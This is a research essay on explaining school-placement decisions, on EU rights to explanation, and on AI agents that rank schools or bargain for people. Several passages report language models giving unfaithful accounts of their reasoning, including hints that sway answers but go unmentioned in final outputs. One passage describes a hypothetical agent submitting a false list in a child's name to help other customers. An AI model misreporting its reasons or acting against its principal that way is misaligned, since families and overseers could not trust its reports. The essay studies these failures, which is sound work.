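Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Explainability in Mechanism Design*, surveyed 19 works on explaining joint decisions. Only seven included a user study, and these dealt with dividing rent, voting, scheduling, sharing payoffs, assigning tasks and conflicts over privacy. None of the seven was about school places, and the only entry under matching theory, Loustalot Knapp's work, had no user study.

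The survey also shows why satisfaction gets so much attention. It describes explanations as a way to persuade people that the procedure was fair even if the result was bad for them. It says that counterfactual advice on how to do better is available to a rejected loan applicant but not for joint decisions. That claim is too broad, since Ana could have got River with a higher priority there.

School-choice experiments have rarely tested more than what people understand before they apply. Hakimov and Raghavan's experiment tested whether participants could verify their own match, but not whether a letter about one child's result helps her family understand correctly what would have changed it.

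Such a test would be simple to run. Researchers could give one group the clerk's answer about River, give another the fuller account of Ben's and Cem's lists and priorities, and then ask both groups whether Ana would have got River if Ben had put Hill first. They could also ask people how satisfied they were with the explanation, and check whether the most satisfied people were the ones who answered correctly.

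## What do school systems tell people, and what does the law require?

Nobody has tested how well families understand the letters that school authorities send every year. New York City's letters are a good place to start because the city publishes an unusual amount about how it makes its offers.

### What a New York family can find out

After parents filed freedom of information requests for lottery numbers, New York began showing each applicant's number before the application deadline, Epicenter NYC reports. When applications opened in 2024, many families were refreshing their accounts to find the number, according to Chalkbeat's *Middle and high school admissions season is here* (2024).

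The number is a string of 32 digits and letters. New York City Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions* explains that the strings sort from 0 to 9 and then from A to F, and that those nearer the start come first. The strings are in base 16, so the first two characters show roughly where a child stands. A number that starts with 5B is 91/256, or about 36 per cent, of the way down the order, and one that starts with B5 is about 71 per cent.

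The city warns that families can't work out their chances from a lottery number alone. In its example, a child is 75th by lottery number among 100 applicants to a programme, but 30 of those ahead of her get a programme they like better. That makes her 45th in line, so she gets a seat if the programme has 50, even though her number seemed too high.

After the match, each family receives an offer letter. A child who gets her third choice automatically goes on the waitlists for her first and second, and the letter includes this information. New York City Public Schools' *Waitlists* adds that parents can follow her position on each list online. Together with the city's general advice, this answers some what-ifs and leaves others open:

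| What the family learns | What-if it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery number | Would the child come before another applicant in the same priority group? | How good a number each programme will require |
| Which priority groups received offers | Would belonging to another group have helped? | How far down the last group the offers went |
| Waitlist position | How many offers must the school make before it is the child's turn? | How close she came in the match |
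| Advice to rank programmes in true order | Would another order have helped? | Which programmes she could have got |

The city also recommends listing at least twelve high school programmes, which used to be the maximum.

Parents could easily mistake a child's waitlist position for a measure of how close the child came to getting a seat. At programmes that don't select by ability, the city draws a new random number for each waitlist. Within a priority group, a child who missed a seat by one place has the same chance of being first on the waitlist as a child who missed by five hundred. This gives children who had a bad number in the match another chance, but a child who is 200th on the waitlist may have come very close to getting in. At programmes that hold auditions, the waitlist position follows the audition score, so it does give some indication of how close the child came.

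Families could once appeal a match in certain circumstances, but the city ended appeals when it introduced the waitlists (Chalkbeat, 2020). Parents can no longer argue that their child's case deserves another look and can only wait for someone else to give up a seat.

The city's description of the offer letter doesn't mention the lottery number of the last child admitted, the figure that would best explain a rejection. Parents may be trying to work it out themselves. *2025 NYC HS Admission Lottery Results* (2025) is an online form where families enter their lottery number, or just its first two or three characters, and the group their child was in at schools that select by grades. With enough answers, someone could estimate each school's cutoff. But the families who fill in the form are probably not a random sample, and an estimate for a small school could be far off.

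### Distrust in San Francisco

San Francisco introduced a matching rule in 2011 and voted in 2018 to replace it, after widespread dissatisfaction among families. For *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) interviewed parents there and analysed the district's policy documents. Parents could rank any of 72 elementary schools. They went on school tours, struggled with disorganised websites and often relied on other parents for advice.

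After reading the policy documents, the two researchers could say only that the district "appears to use" top trading cycles (TTC), which would make it a second user alongside New Orleans. Parents therefore had little chance of checking a result against the rule.

Clearer letters would have solved only part of the problem. Some parents had no car and couldn't consider schools without a bus route. A council representing African American parents wanted the district to create good programmes in neighbourhoods that lacked them. For these families, the change that mattered most was a better school nearby, which a letter about rankings and priorities would not have mentioned. Robertson and Salehi point out that the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

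In 2014 a doctoral student showed San Francisco policymakers simulations of what would happen under a different order of priorities. The policymakers then rejected a proposal to put local children ahead of children from underserved neighbourhoods. Robertson and Salehi would like families to have similar tools.

### The right to an explanation

New York and San Francisco don't have to follow European law, but suppose that Ana lives in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that significantly affect them and that a computer program makes without human involvement, whether or not the program uses AI. A school assignment probably qualifies if no official reviews the program's results before they take effect. Ana's parents could then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15.

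In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this information must include. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score, which suggested that her credit was very good.

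The explanation she received therefore contradicted the decision. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". If the Austrian court found that the real assessment differed from the one she had received, the agency would have to explain how it had reached the real one. This comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, since an account that merely sounds reasonable would not describe what the agency did.

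The Court also held that a company can't meet its duty by handing over an algorithm or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. By that standard, Ana's district would have to do more than publish the rules of deferred acceptance (DA) or send her parents the table of four rounds, even though the procedure is complicated. This seems sensible, because people in the Cornell experiment who had learned the steps understood hardly better than others why an honest list was safe. New York publishes the code that generates its lottery numbers, which helps people check that the draw ignores a child's background but doesn't explain why a particular child didn't get into a school.

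For credit assessments like this one, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The Court left the Austrian court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough, and didn't require one in every case.

People have a separate right to see the data an organisation holds about them and check that it is correct. This could have helped families in Gothenburg, where the computer had the wrong distances between homes and schools.

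### Is deferred acceptance AI?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system, if those decisions significantly affect people who believe the effect harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, notes that this right applies even when a human makes the final decision. The right could therefore help Ana's parents if an official had approved the program's results and the district argued that the decision wasn't fully automated.

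Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But in June 2026 the European Union adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For education and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out. The amendments did not change Article 86's date. Because the right depends on a classification that doesn't apply yet, it is unclear whether anyone can use it before the end of 2027. Public authorities that already use a high-risk system by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they change its design significantly.

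The district may never have to comply with the Act if its program isn't an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. People specified every step of DA, and the program doesn't learn from earlier applicants. Anyone with the same inputs could work out the same allocation by hand. Plain DA therefore probably falls outside the Act.

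The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of high-risk AI systems, including programs that automatically assign children to public schools using their addresses, catchment areas, siblings and the number of places. But the page doesn't discuss whether a fixed matching rule is an AI system. The Commission published the guidelines behind the page as a draft for comment in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

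A system doesn't have to learn from data to count as AI. The Digital Omnibus lists types of AI system for the bodies that certify them, and one type is systems based on search and optimisation. A program that searches for the allocation with the best average rank, like the one in the Amsterdam survey, is therefore a harder case than DA. If a district used machine learning to predict which children would do well at River and based its priorities on the predictions, the Act would almost certainly cover that part of the process.

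### When the reasons are in other children's files

Ana's parents have a stronger case under the GDPR, but the Court's suggestion helps them less than it would help someone refused a phone contract. Ana's own data are mainly her list and whatever determines her priorities, so the district could write: "No other ranking would have got you into River. You would have got in if you had been first in its priority order."

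Both statements are true and may well satisfy the law. But they leave out Ben's preference for Hill over Park, without which Ana would have got the seat.

Other people's data also came up in the Austrian case. An expert appointed by the court wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's assessment, so that she could check whether her score was consistent with them. Those scores would have been evidence about the decision but played no part in causing it, unlike the boys' lists in Ana's case.

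It isn't clear that Ana has a right to hear about the boys' lists. The Court of Justice said the right covers how an organisation used the personal data of the person who asks, which would mean Ana's list and priorities. But it also referred to a right to an explanation of the mechanism and its result, and nobody can fully explain why DA sent Ana to Park without referring to the boys' lists.

If the district thinks the information it owes Ana includes the boys' data, it can't refuse all explanation. It must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs her interests against the boys' and decides how much she may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case.

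An authority that has all the lists could rerun the rule and confirm to Ana's parents that the letter is correct. They would have more reason to believe it, but they still wouldn't know why Cem needed the River seat. The authority could also allow the district to disclose part of the explanation without names, for example that a child with higher priority at another school had taken the place that River's new pupil wanted. With only three applicants, Ana would know at once that these were Ben and Cem, but in a city with 70,000 applicants nobody could easily identify either child.

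### What a cutoff gives away

The district can avoid most of this difficulty by telling Ana the cutoff: "River had one seat. The child who got it was first in the priority order, and you were second." This short explanation shows how the district used Ana's priority without mentioning anyone's list.

If Ana knows River's priority order, she learns nothing about the boys from this letter that she couldn't already have worked out. Cem is the only child ahead of her there, so she knows he has the seat once River rejects her. She could also deduce that Cem had ranked River second if she were told "Without Ben you would have got River".

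A cutoff can still contain personal data, because it is the priority of the last child admitted. If a village school admits by distance and announces that this child lives 412 metres away, the neighbours may know who it is. A range such as 400 to 450 metres would protect the child better, but a rejected family living 430 metres away could no longer use it to check their result. A lottery number is safer to publish because it contains no information about the child who drew it.

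The cutoff is less useful to Ana's parents if they want to contest the decision, and the Court said that enabling people to do so is the main purpose of the right to this information. They would know from River's cutoff to question Ana's priority at River, or perhaps Cem's. But suppose the mistake is at Hill, where Ben ranked first because his parents gave a false address and should have ranked below Cem. With the correct order, Cem would have got Hill and Ana would have got River. Everything in Ana's letter and all the data the district holds about her would still be accurate, and her parents would have no reason to ask about Hill, the school she ranked last.

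## What must an AI agent explain when it submits the report?

Suppose that instead of filling in the form themselves, Ana's parents tell an AI agent what they want from a school, and the agent ranks the schools and submits the list. The district still uses deferred acceptance (DA) and publishes the rule, but nobody publishes how the agent turns the parents' wishes into a list. If Ana is assigned to Park, her parents may have questions for the agent as well as the district.

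Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, notes that AI agents now have technical standards for using tools, making payments and proving their identity, but none that determ’ines who gets a scarce resource. For now, agents that compete for places will probably be subject to rules designed for people.

### Agents under five rules

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tests how well such rules work when language models submit the lists. Each simulated market had five applicants and five places. An agent acting for an applicant received that applicant's true preference order, everyone else's preferences, all the priorities and a description of the rule, and could submit any list.

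The researchers compared DA, top trading cycles (TTC), immediate acceptance, random serial dictatorship and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA), with all priority waivers automatic. They used five sets of preferences and priorities, and described each market as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 3,000 markets per rule. In further markets, the agents had no rule and had to negotiate.

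The rules usually did better than negotiation. DA gave a stable allocation in at least 86 per cent of runs in every setting, while agents negotiating with randomly assigned partners reached one in at most 60 per cent. Random serial dictatorship was efficient for the applicants in at least 99 per cent of runs, compared with at most 46 per cent for negotiation with randomly assigned partners. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better than those with assigned partners, and in three settings 99 or 100 per cent of their allocations were stable.

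DA always produces a stable outcome if everyone submits an honest list, so its unstable outcomes came from dishonest lists. The table shows how often agents were honest, alongside results from earlier experiments with people that the paper cites.

| Rule | Strategy-proof? | Honest lists, agents | Honest lists, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| DA | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
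| EADA | No | 87% | About 70% |
| TTC | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini, usually above EADA with GPT | 56–96% |
| Immediate acceptance | No | Far lower than under the other rules | – |

The comparison with people is best for DA and EADA, because the figures come from the same two sets of preferences and the researchers reused the human experiment's instructions.

Agents mostly behaved as theory predicts, but not always. TTC is strategy-proof and EADA isn't, yet Gemini was generally more honest under EADA. When the researchers described the market as being about jobs, false lists made TTC inefficient in more than half the runs for some sets of preferences. Honest lists would have made it efficient every time. Agents were also more honest than people under EADA, although the researchers had expected the opposite because they thought agents would be better at spotting chances to manipulate it.

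Under immediate acceptance, agents that submitted false lists often got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under EADA, false lists often backfired, even in markets where the right false list could have helped. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents had misunderstood the rule or overthought it. The agents were also less honest when the same market was described as a job market rather than as a school or nursery market.

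Some agents named the rule or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions contained neither. They may have remembered from their training data that honesty is safe under DA, rather than working it out. If so, they might do worse under a rule that a district has just invented.

In the paper's appendix, the instructions labelled DA also contain the second stage of EADA. If the agents had received that text, the DA figures would be weak evidence of how agents behave under DA. It is probably a printing error, because agents with identical instructions would be unlikely to have been more honest under one rule in almost every setting.

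The markets were small, everyone's preferences were public, and both models are about a year old. A more important limitation for Ana's parents is that every agent started with its applicant's true order of preference, which a real agent has to find out first.

### Who is responsible for a bad result?

The person an agent acts for is its principal. A principal's disappointing result can have four causes, and each calls for a different comparison:

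| Possible cause | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The agent misread its principal | The family's true order and the order the agent recorded |
| The agent ranked badly or tactically | The order the agent recorded and the list it submitted |
| Other lists put the school out of reach | The school the family wanted and the child's menu |
| The district departed from its rule | The announced result and a rerun on the submitted lists |

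The menu of schools open to a child also shows whether an agent's mistake left the child with a worse placement. Ana's menu contained only Park, so no ranking by her agent could have got her into River.

Ben's menu was {Hill, Park}. If an agent had listed Park above Hill, he would have got Park instead of Hill. If it had listed Hill first and River last, it would have misrepresented his preferences without harming him, because he would still have got Hill.

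This division of responsibility is inferred from Hammond's theorem about menus and strategy-proofness, not from an experiment. Hoshino and colleagues measured how often agents were honest, but they didn't test whether menus help anyone work out what an agent did wrong.

A menu can show that Ana's agent made no mistake, but it can't show whether the other agents made one. Suppose Ben really prefers Park to Hill, but his agent submits River, Hill, Park by mistake. The lists are then the ones we started with, so Ana gets Park, Ben gets Hill and Cem gets River. With Ben's correct list, Ana would have got River, Ben Park and Cem Hill. The mistake by Ben's agent made all three children worse off. The district followed its rule and Ana's agent did nothing wrong, but "the rule worked as designed" would be a poor explanation of why Ana didn't get River.

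What an agent has to explain also depends on the rule. Under DA, the agent can't improve Ben's result by departing from his true order, so it only has to show that it understood that order and submitted it. Under immediate acceptance, Ben would do better to list Hill first, so his agent has to explain why it did or didn't rank tactically and what it believed about the other applicants.

An agent's misreading of its user is harder to detect than a wrong list. *Choice via AI* (2026) shows that an adviser can make perfectly consistent recommendations and still misinterpret what its user is choosing between. In one example, someone wants a paper from the economics literature, and the AI adviser, which understands "economics" more broadly, recommends one from the *Annual Review of Political Science*. So although Ben's agent always ranks schools in the same order, that doesn't show that the order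 is his.

The agent can reduce this risk by showing the family what it has understood before submitting anything. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) described people's inferred preferences to them in plain language and let them edit the descriptions. The edits made predictions of people's later choices more accurate in experiments on moral dilemmas and choosing films, with about 450 people each.

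Parents also need to know whether they can safely be frank with the agent. A strategy-proof rule makes it safe to send the district an honest list, but it doesn't necessarily make it safe to give the agent an honest description. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that an honest description is best exactly when no other description would lead the agent to a better action.

In one of Dube's examples, a bidder values an item at 100 and would do best to bid 50. Her agent has a safety rule that caps bids at 40 per cent of the stated value, so if she states her value honestly, it bids 40. She can get it to bid 50 by claiming a value of 125. Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers, and with each of them, users could have gained by exaggerating.

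An agent that ranks schools could create the same problem. Suppose it gives travel time twice the weight parents ask for, and Park is closer to Ben's home than Hill. His parents describe their wishes honestly, but the agent ranks Park above Hill, and Ben misses out on Hill. His parents would have done better to understate how much they care about travel. The agent should therefore tell parents about any such adjustment, even though the district's rule is strategy-proof.

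### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

Ben's parents could ask the agent why it ranked Hill above Park. It will nearly always give an answer, but that answer may not be faithful. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the model, and unsound if it cites something that didn't.

An agent can choose well for its principal and still explain its choices poorly. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a language model to choose products for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had random preferences about five features, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The model saw examples of choices, but not the preferences behind them. The researchers then asked it how much weight each feature had.

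Partway through training, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the characters' real preferences, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. Smaller models from the same family also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate.

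An earlier study, *Self-Interpretability* (2025), used the same kind of test on two other models. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the models' reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices, but the models may have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences instead of observing how they decided.

Other researchers introduce an influence on the model's answer and check whether its written reasoning identifies it as one. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint towards a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor favoured it. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their written reasoning cited the hint as an influence in 69.7 per cent of those. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across individual models. For hints that appealed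 to an expert, it was 53.9 per cent across all models.

Such percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of scoring the same cases gave 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7. Young's figure for the model DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, while a 2025 study with less explicit hints found 39 per cent for the same model and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Parents would usually read only the agent's final answer, which may reveal much less than its reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. If a school's advertising swayed Ben's agent, his parents might never learn of it.

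Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a test closer to ranking schools. Small open models chose between candidates with short profiles and explained what was missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added the missing fact and asked again. In one version of the experiment, adding that fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but two other versions showed no clear difference. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

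*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that, on average, models' explanations help predict what the model will do in other cases. Still, about 7 per cent of the explanations from leading models were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It did nothing and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

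Parents also can't rely on an agent to say what would have changed its choice. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models for the smallest change to an input that would alter their own prediction. The models usually suggested changes too small to alter it. So if Ben's agent says it would have preferred Park had the journey been five minutes shorter, someone should check by running the agent again with the shorter journey.

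Developers publish little that would help parents judge how much to trust a particular model. As of November 2026, no leading developer had reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had reported some results but used different methods.

The district's part of the explanation is much easier to check, because an auditor can rerun DA and confirm that Ben's menu was {Hill, Park}. It's better to use a short program for this than to ask a language model to work out the allocation. In *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (2025), all seven models tested struggled to find stable allocations in the hardest cases. Today's models are much more capable, but a program's result is still easier to verify.

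The provider can rerun the agent too, if it has kept the conversation and the same version of the model. It could start by presenting the schools in a different order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often change how they weigh identical investments when the labels or positions change, and that adding a clearly worse option can shift their choice between the original two. An agent's output can also vary between runs, so the provider would need many runs. It might find that the agent ranked Hill above Park in 95 of 100 runs with one order and 60 of 100 with another. The order of the schools would then be part of the explanation, even if the agent hadn't mentioned it.

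Because of these difficulties, an agent's message to Ben's parents should rely on records wherever it can: "You approved the order River, Hill, Park on 3 March, and the district received that list. Given the other families' lists, Ben could have had Hill or Park. You ranked Hill higher." The parents can check the first sentence themselves, and the district or an auditor can confirm the second. No part of the message depends on the model's ability to explain its own behavior.

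### One model for many families

All these what-ifs change one child's list and keep the others the same, which makes less sense if the same model wrote several of the lists.

Language models tend to make similar choices. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that in experiments without incentives, their choices were much more similar than people's. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites coordination games in which people's choices became more varied when variety was rewarded, but models' choices stayed about as similar as before. Using different models helps only partly, because even different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025).

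Suppose one model serves Ana, Ben and Cem, and an outdated inspection report leads it to rank Hill last for everyone. Ana's list doesn't change, because Hill was already her last choice. Ben's and Cem's lists are now wrong, and all three lists read River, Park, Hill. DA still sends Ana to Park, Ben to Hill and Cem to River, as it did with their true lists.

Cem's menu is now {River, Hill}, and he actually prefers Hill. A rerun that corrects only his list gets him into Hill, so his agent seems to have kept him out of his first choice. But if the provider had corrected the model, Ben's list would also have changed, restoring the original market, in which Cem goes to River.

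Both what-ifs are true, but they describe different changes. Cem's parents could have told their agent to ignore the inspection report without changing the other two lists. If the fault is in the model itself, however, it may be impossible to change how the model treats the report for Cem without also changing it for Ben. "You lost Hill because of your agent's mistake" is then misleading unless the explanation adds that it assumes Ben's agent, which made the same mistake, stays uncorrected.

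The same thing can happen on a larger scale. If one model writes a third of the lists in a large city, an update to it could change thousands of lists at once, and last year's cutoffs would poorly predict this year's.

DA's guarantee still holds if one model wrote all the lists, but it applies to only one applicant at a time. A provider that serves all three families may have a reason to submit a false list. If the provider moved Park to the top of Ana's list in the original market, she would still get Park, and both boys would get their first choice.

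A provider that wanted as many satisfied customers as possible might be tempted to do this. Ana's menu would show that she lost nothing, but her agent would have submitted a false list in her name to benefit other customers. It would be more honest for the agent to ask Ana's parents first and tell them who stands to gain, much as Kesten proposed asking students to waive priorities that don't help them.

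Similar lists don't necessarily mean that something is wrong, since many families in a town may want River for the same good reasons. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm for all decisions of a kind makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere. In the inspection report example, the shared mistake didn't change anyone's school, but correcting it for Cem alone would have.

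## Can a result be explained when the agents follow no published rule?

The district can rerun deferred acceptance (DA) to find out what result a different list would have produced, even if Ben's agent ranks the schools badly. When agents bargain with each other, there is no rule to rerun. The result depends on their conversation, which may go differently next time even with the same agents and instructions.

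### One bicycle, two prices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The company's model Claude first interviewed each person about what to sell, what to buy and how to bargain. The agents then haggled in a chat channel. They followed no set procedure and could not consult the people they represented. The market ran four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

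One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The seller can't tell from these two sales how much of the $27 difference was due to her model, because the $65 sale took place in an all-Opus run, where many of the other agents were different too, and agents got their turns in random order. Using all 782 sales, Anthropic estimated that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less for the same item on average and an Opus seller got $2.68 more, about a tenth of the difference in the bicycle's price.

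Sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and the rest could be due to chance. The results therefore don't support advising people to bargain harder, either. Participants didn't notice the difference between the models, giving Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale with "fair" in the middle.

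The district's explanations don't work in this market. River's cutoff explains a rejection because DA applies it to everyone, but the $65 price doesn't show whether the agent would have sold to another buyer for the same amount. There is no menu to compute either, because the other agents submit nothing in advance and respond to whatever the seller's agent writes. If the seller's agent opens at $90 instead of $75, the buyer's agent may offer more, haggle for longer or look for another bicycle. A what-if analysis has to allow for these reactions, so it gives a range of prices.

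### When the others react

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, measure how much of an effect comes from such reactions. In their example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. At step 10 the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. Had the clinician given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82 per cent. The calculation amounts to comparing three versions of events:

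| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions by clinician and AI | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As they were | 0% |
| Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 37.4% |
| Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 82% |

The later decisions account for 37.4 of the 82 points, or 45.6 per cent of the effect. The rest comes from what the drug does to the patient. Changing the treatment first and the decisions afterwards can give a different split. The researchers also divide the decisions' share between the clinician and the AI, building on *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which measures only the effect that passes through chosen agents. When two agents haggle over a bicycle, nearly all the effect of a higher opening price would probably pass through the other agent's replies.

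Even unlimited records can't settle this kind of what-if on their own. Suppose bicycles sell in half of all runs when the agent opens at $75, and also in half when it opens at $60. The same circumstances might lead to a sale at either price, in which case a seller who failed at $75 would also have failed at $60. Or the two prices might work in opposite circumstances, in which case she would certainly have sold at $60. Both accounts fit the records. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore have to assume something about how chance works, and figures like the 82 per cent depend on that assumption. A company that reruns its agents can report how often each result occurred, but it can't be sure what would have happened in the original run.

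### Choosing the explanation people like

*AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019) proposes a research programme for systems that balance several people's preferences, with the aim of increasing user satisfaction. In one example, a ride-sharing app assigns Bob to a taxi with Alice, who is dropped off first. Bob's explanation could be that her stop adds only five minutes to his trip, that dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers, that she has to teach at eight, or that sharing saves him $10. The paper suggests using a program that generates several explanations and sends Bob the one predicted to satisfy him most.

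They assume that the statements are true and recognise that Alice may not want Bob to know her timetable. But a true statement can still be irrelevant to the decision. Bob would presumably save $10 whoever got out first, so the saving can't be why the taxi drops Alice first. He will still be told about the saving if that message pleases him most.

### Summaries of what agents learned

Some agents learn together by trial and error, a method called multi-agent reinforcement learning. What they learn is a joint policy, which gives the probability of each combination of actions in each situation. It is usually far too large for anyone to read. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, summarise it in three steps:

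1. People choose yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has found the victim of an accident.
2. A program observes the trained robots, treats all situations with the same features as one state, and counts how often each state follows another.
3. The program finds the most probable route from start to finish and lists which robots complete which tasks along it.

This reduced 63 states and 577 transitions for three rescue robots to a chart with three columns. The chart shows a drone and a ground vehicle rescuing the victim, two ground vehicles clearing an obstacle, and the drone putting out a fire.

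The most probable route may still be uncommon. If it has seven moves, each with a probability of 80 per cent, the robots follow the whole route in only about one run in five.

Users can also ask when the robots do something, why they don't, or what they do in a given situation. For a "when" question, the program looks for the shortest logical formula that separates the states in which the action occurs from the others. A basic version answered that the drone rescues the victim when it has found the victim and a certain ground vehicle has not found the fire or has not found the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue, though the answer may fit the recorded states. The improved version uses people's knowledge of the task to consider only the relevant robots and features. It answered that the drone and one of the ground vehicles must have found the victim.

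In a study with 116 people, those who read the improved answers got an average of 5.2 out of six questions about the robots right, while those who read the basic answers got 2.3. These scores are better evidence than a satisfaction rating. But the improvement came from telling the program in advance what could be relevant, which is much harder to do when nobody knows why an agent acted.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes these answers as reliable because they come directly from the module that produces the behaviour, but notes that they cover likely paths rather than one particular run. A person asking about their own result needs an account of the run that produced it. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) provide such an account for robots that each act on their own observations, without a shared clock.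 Their program uses the robots' logs to draw a diagram of which tasks came before which, and leaves the order open where the logs don't settle it. They prove that the diagram contains each robot's full sequence of tasks and never contradicts it. The program also answers questions about several runs, using "may" where the order is unclear.

The diagram accurately records one run, but it doesn't show what caused what. One task can come before another without being necessary for it.

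### Questioning a simulator

Finding causes requires changing something and seeing what happens. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this for self-driving cars in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, the researchers' program goes back to a moment before the manoeuvre, simulates 100 alternative continuations, and checks which actions by other cars tend to accompany the lane change.

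Their later system, AXIS, has a language model choose the changes. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, describe how it works:

1. The language model receives the user's question and a description of what the cars did.
2. It chooses a query. It can add a car, remove one, make one act differently at a given time, or look up what a car was doing.
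3. The simulator plays out the changed scene, and a program turns the result into text.
4. The language model writes a provisional explanation, then either asks another question or stops. It writes the final explanation after at most ten rounds.

In one scenario, a car cuts in front of another and slows down to turn right, and the car behind moves to the left lane. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly wrote that the first car had created space by moving ahead. With AXIS, it correctly explained that the second car had changed lanes to avoid slowing down. When the simulator removes the first car, the second stays in its lane.

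The tests covered ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five scenarios had ordinary driving, two had an irrational driver and three had hidden vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with the researchers' own and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used each explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. No people took part. In the table, the first figure is for the model alone and the second is for the model with AXIS.

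| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
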